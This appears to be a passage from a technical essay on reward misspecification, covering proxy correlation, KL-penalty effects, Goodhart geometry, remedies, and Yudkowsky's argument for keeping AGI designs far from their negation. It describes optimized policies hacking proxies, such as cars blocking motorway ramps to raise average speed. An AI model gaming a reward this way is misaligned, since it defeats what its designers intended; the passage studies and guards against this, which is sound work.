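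√(action-influence under the proxy / action-influence under the true definition) × correlation,

where the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions. A proxy with four times the influence and a correlation of 0.6 gives 1.2 times the improvement. With the same influence and a correlation of −0.6, it makes the policy worse by 1.2 times the improvement the true definition would have given. The influence can't reveal which has happened, because it is never negative.

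Action-influence isn't exactly sign-blind, since it divides by the mean. If a policy chooses equally between actions that succeed 5% and 15% of the time, one round of training with correct labels raises its success rate from 10% to 12.5%, while one round with reversed labels lowers it only to 9.7%. If the actions succeed 85% and 95% of the time, correct labels raise the rate from 90% to 90.3%, and reversed labels lower it to 87.5%. This training method copies whatever the labels mark as success, so it changes the policy most when labeled successes are rare.

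Simplicity is no better as a guide to what somebody wants, because negating a reward barely changes its description length.

### What a sign check misses

The main objection to worrying about signs is that complete reversals are rare. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's preference ordering. Negation reverses the whole ordering, but a reward can also get most of the ordering right and still misrank the outcomes an optimizer reaches.

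Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that optimizing −R shouldn't count as reward hacking, since −R is not a reasonable proxy for R. They require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some ordinary "base" policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

This definition was tested in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed normally means shorter commutes, but a few self-driving cars learned to raise it by blocking a motorway's entrance ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them stayed stuck. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better and the units differ by row. The last column gives the best result with a penalty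 for moving away from the base policy.

| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | rewards speed instead of short commutes | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic response | omits political costs | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.2 |
| Blood glucose control | puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
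| Language model | comes from a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | also rewards standing in a sprinkler | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 |

All five proxies correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, so they would all have passed a sign check. Each still led to hacking when a policy optimized it without a penalty.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer has the highest score, but because it is rare, the correlation between score and quality over the model's answers is still 0.88, and the proxy ranks 92% of the pairs of different answers correctly.

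Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide a formula for what happens next. If a model optimizes a proxy r under a KL penalty of strength λ, the average true reward rises by the covariance, over the original model's answers, between the true reward and

e^(r/λ) / (average of e^(r/λ)).

Under a strong penalty, e^(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, so the gain is roughly the ordinary covariance of the two rewards divided by λ. The sign of the correlation then determines whether the model improves. Under a weak penalty, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring answers, however rare they were. Applying the formula to the three answers gives:

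| λ | Good answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

A correlation measured before training therefore reliably predicts only the effects of light optimization. The negated proxy scores the middling answer highest, so fully optimizing it gives an average quality of 0.6. In this example, the proxy with the right sign does more harm than its negation when both are fully optimized.

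Other work finds the same rise and fall more generally. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for methods that select among a model's answers, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once as the selection gets stronger. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from an earlier empirical law for trained models, in which the true reward grows like the square root of the permitted KL divergence and then falls once the divergence passes a threshold. The paper points out that this threshold must depend on how many human comparisons were used to build the proxy, which the earlier law leaves out.

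According to Shang and colleagues, wrong rewards also have a negligible effect on training if the model gives the affected answers rarely enough at the start. But in their theorem, the highest starting probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time.

### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in the same space. The further a policy's point lies in that direction, the higher the policy's return.

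The angle between two rewards, measured after removing the parts that can't affect the ranking of policies, is 0° if they rank all policies identically and 180° if one is the negation of the other. Negating one of them changes an angle of θ to 180° − θ. A sign check tests whether the angle is below 90°. If it is, and training starts inside the solid and follows the steepest path up the proxy, the true reward is guaranteed to rise at first. But when the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and continue along that face, and the true reward may fall in the new direction.

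Suppose a machine has two dials, x and y, which each go from 0 to 1. The true reward is x − y/2, but a programmer writes x + y, so the y term has the wrong sign. The angle between these rewards is about 72°.

| Stage of training on the proxy | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| y reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

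Raising both dials helps until x can go no higher. After that, only y changes, and the machine ends up worse than it started.

Karwowski and colleagues generated 30,400 combinations of small tasks and proxies, making each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one in different proportions. In 19.3% of the combinations, the true reward fell from an earlier peak as optimization increased. The figure depends on how they generated the tasks, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

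They also derive a rule that stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward, where θ is the largest angle the team assumes between the proxy and the true reward. For the two dials, the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit at first and 1 after x reaches its limit, so the rule stops training at the best point on the path. The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to be safe for every possible true reward within the angle. It gives no protection if the real angle is larger than the team assumed, as it would be after a complete reversal.

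Some risk remains at every angle above 0°. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a new proof of a 2022 theorem by Skalse, Howe and colleagues. The theorem applies to sets of policies that allow small adjustments in every direction, such as the set of all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. If two rewards never rank two of these policies in opposite orders, either they rank all the policies identically or one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the direction in which a small change of policy raises each reward fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some change raises one reward while lowering the other.

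The cart shows why the adjustable probabilities matter. Suppose its four behaviours have true returns of 5, 2, 0 and −1, and a proxy gives them returns of 5, 2, 0 and 0. The proxy ties the last two behaviours but never puts any two in the wrong order. A cart that goes left and presses green 10% of the time, and otherwise goes right and presses red, averages 0.5 under the proxy and −0.4 under the true reward. A cart that always goes left and presses red earns 0 under both, so the first cart is better under the proxy but worse under the true reward.

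The theorem doesn't limit the size of such disagreements, and many will be too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges this, which is one reason it also studies disagreements above a chosen size.

### Remedies still need the sign

These results show that a sign check isn't enough. They don't make it unnecessary, because the usual remedies for partial errors assume that the proxy points roughly the right way. The penalty used by Laidlaw and colleagues in *Correlated Proxies* comes with a guarantee that

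true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, χ² measures how far the policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's, and both gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall. The theorem requires r to be positive, so it gives no guarantee to a team whose reward is reversed.

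The penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. In the glucose task, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step add up to dangerous blood sugar levels. Penalties on changes in individual actions never beat the base policy there, but penalties on changes in the states the patient reached did.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. This covers many partial errors, but a team still has to know the reward's sign to choose the right set. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models reduces hacking under certain assumptions, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging wouldn't help if a bug in shared code reversed the sign of every model's reward.

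The sign should also be checked again as the model changes. In their survey of unreliable graders, Gupta and Joshi describe one that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. If it passed 90% of correct answers throughout, its Youden index would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.07, so the sign would still be right but the index would be close to zero.

### Keeping a design away from its negation

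Checks reduce e, the chance of a direction error. Another approach is to reduce L, the harm if one happens. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposed this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. He defines a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death", an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AGI's design should be far from any design that would produce such an outcome.

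If designers write down exactly what people value, as a function V, and build an AGI to maximize it, their design is very close to that of an AGI that maximizes −V, for the same reason that V and −V have nearly the same description length. A single wrong sign would give an AGI a precise account of the worst possible world and the goal of creating it. Yudkowsky adds that an extortionist could use the same information, since the minimum of V is the most effective threat against an AGI that cares about V.

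Yudkowsky considers a patch that adds a decoy, W, to the AGI's goal, V. W makes the worst possible event something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of V + W flips, the AGI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. He thinks the patch would fail because the AGI would see that the decoy is the only reason anyone would make such paper, and would leave W out of any successor it built. A decoy event that happens occasionally anyway might avoid this problem, if W had so little weight that the AGI spent little effort preventing the event. Even then, the decoy protects only against a flip of the whole sum, because an error that reversed V alone would leave the AGI minimizing V.

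Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AGI a full account of human values. It would instead carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". Flipping the sign of its goal would then not single out anything worse than death.

The common label sets a minimum reward, and the three-way example used for GPT-2 shows its effect. In that example, explicit text scored −4, and reversing the sign made 98% of the output explicit. If the designers had raised that score to 0, the score of neutral text, the same reversal would have made 93% of the output neutral and only 1.4% explicit. With the correct sign, however, explicit text would make up about 0.3% of the output instead of almost none, because it would no longer score lower than neutral text.

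The harm model gives a rough idea of when a restricted design is worth the lost benefit. Suppose the design delivers only 80% of the benefit but reduces L from 1,000 to 1. It has a higher expected value than the unrestricted design if the probability of a direction error is above about 0.02%.

Critics doubt that the probability is nearly that high. In *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion, one commenter argues that people already look for flipped signs and that nearly everything else about the AGI would have to be right for a flipped sign to cause such a catastrophe. An AGI with a wrong description of human welfare would use people as raw material rather than minimize their welfare. Another participant replies that the 2019 accident with GPT-2 seems to have been exactly this kind of error.

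The GPT-2 accident is good evidence that such a bug can go uncaught before training, but weaker evidence that one could cause a catastrophe. GPT-2 had already learned to write before it was trained on the reversed reward, so it stayed fluent. A system that learned everything from a reversed reward would probably behave badly while it was still weak, when people could notice and stop it. Yudkowsky's argument applies best to a capable system that receives an explicit goal late in its development. He argues that the outcome would be so bad that even tiny probabilities are worth avoiding, without claiming that it is likely. He also thinks it can feasibly be avoided because so few designs lead to it, whereas any AGI powerful enough to be useful is unavoidably close to one that would destroy the world.

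Readers raise two further objections in the comments on another copy of the article, Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. The first is that a system probably can't learn what people value without also learning what they hate, since valuing something means preferring it to something else. Giving the worst outcomes a common label partly answers this, because it removes only the comparisons among those outcomes. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that an AGI that treats death and anything worse as equally bad has no reason to choose the lesser evil if forced to choose between them. It also wouldn't help a severely ill person who is begging to die.
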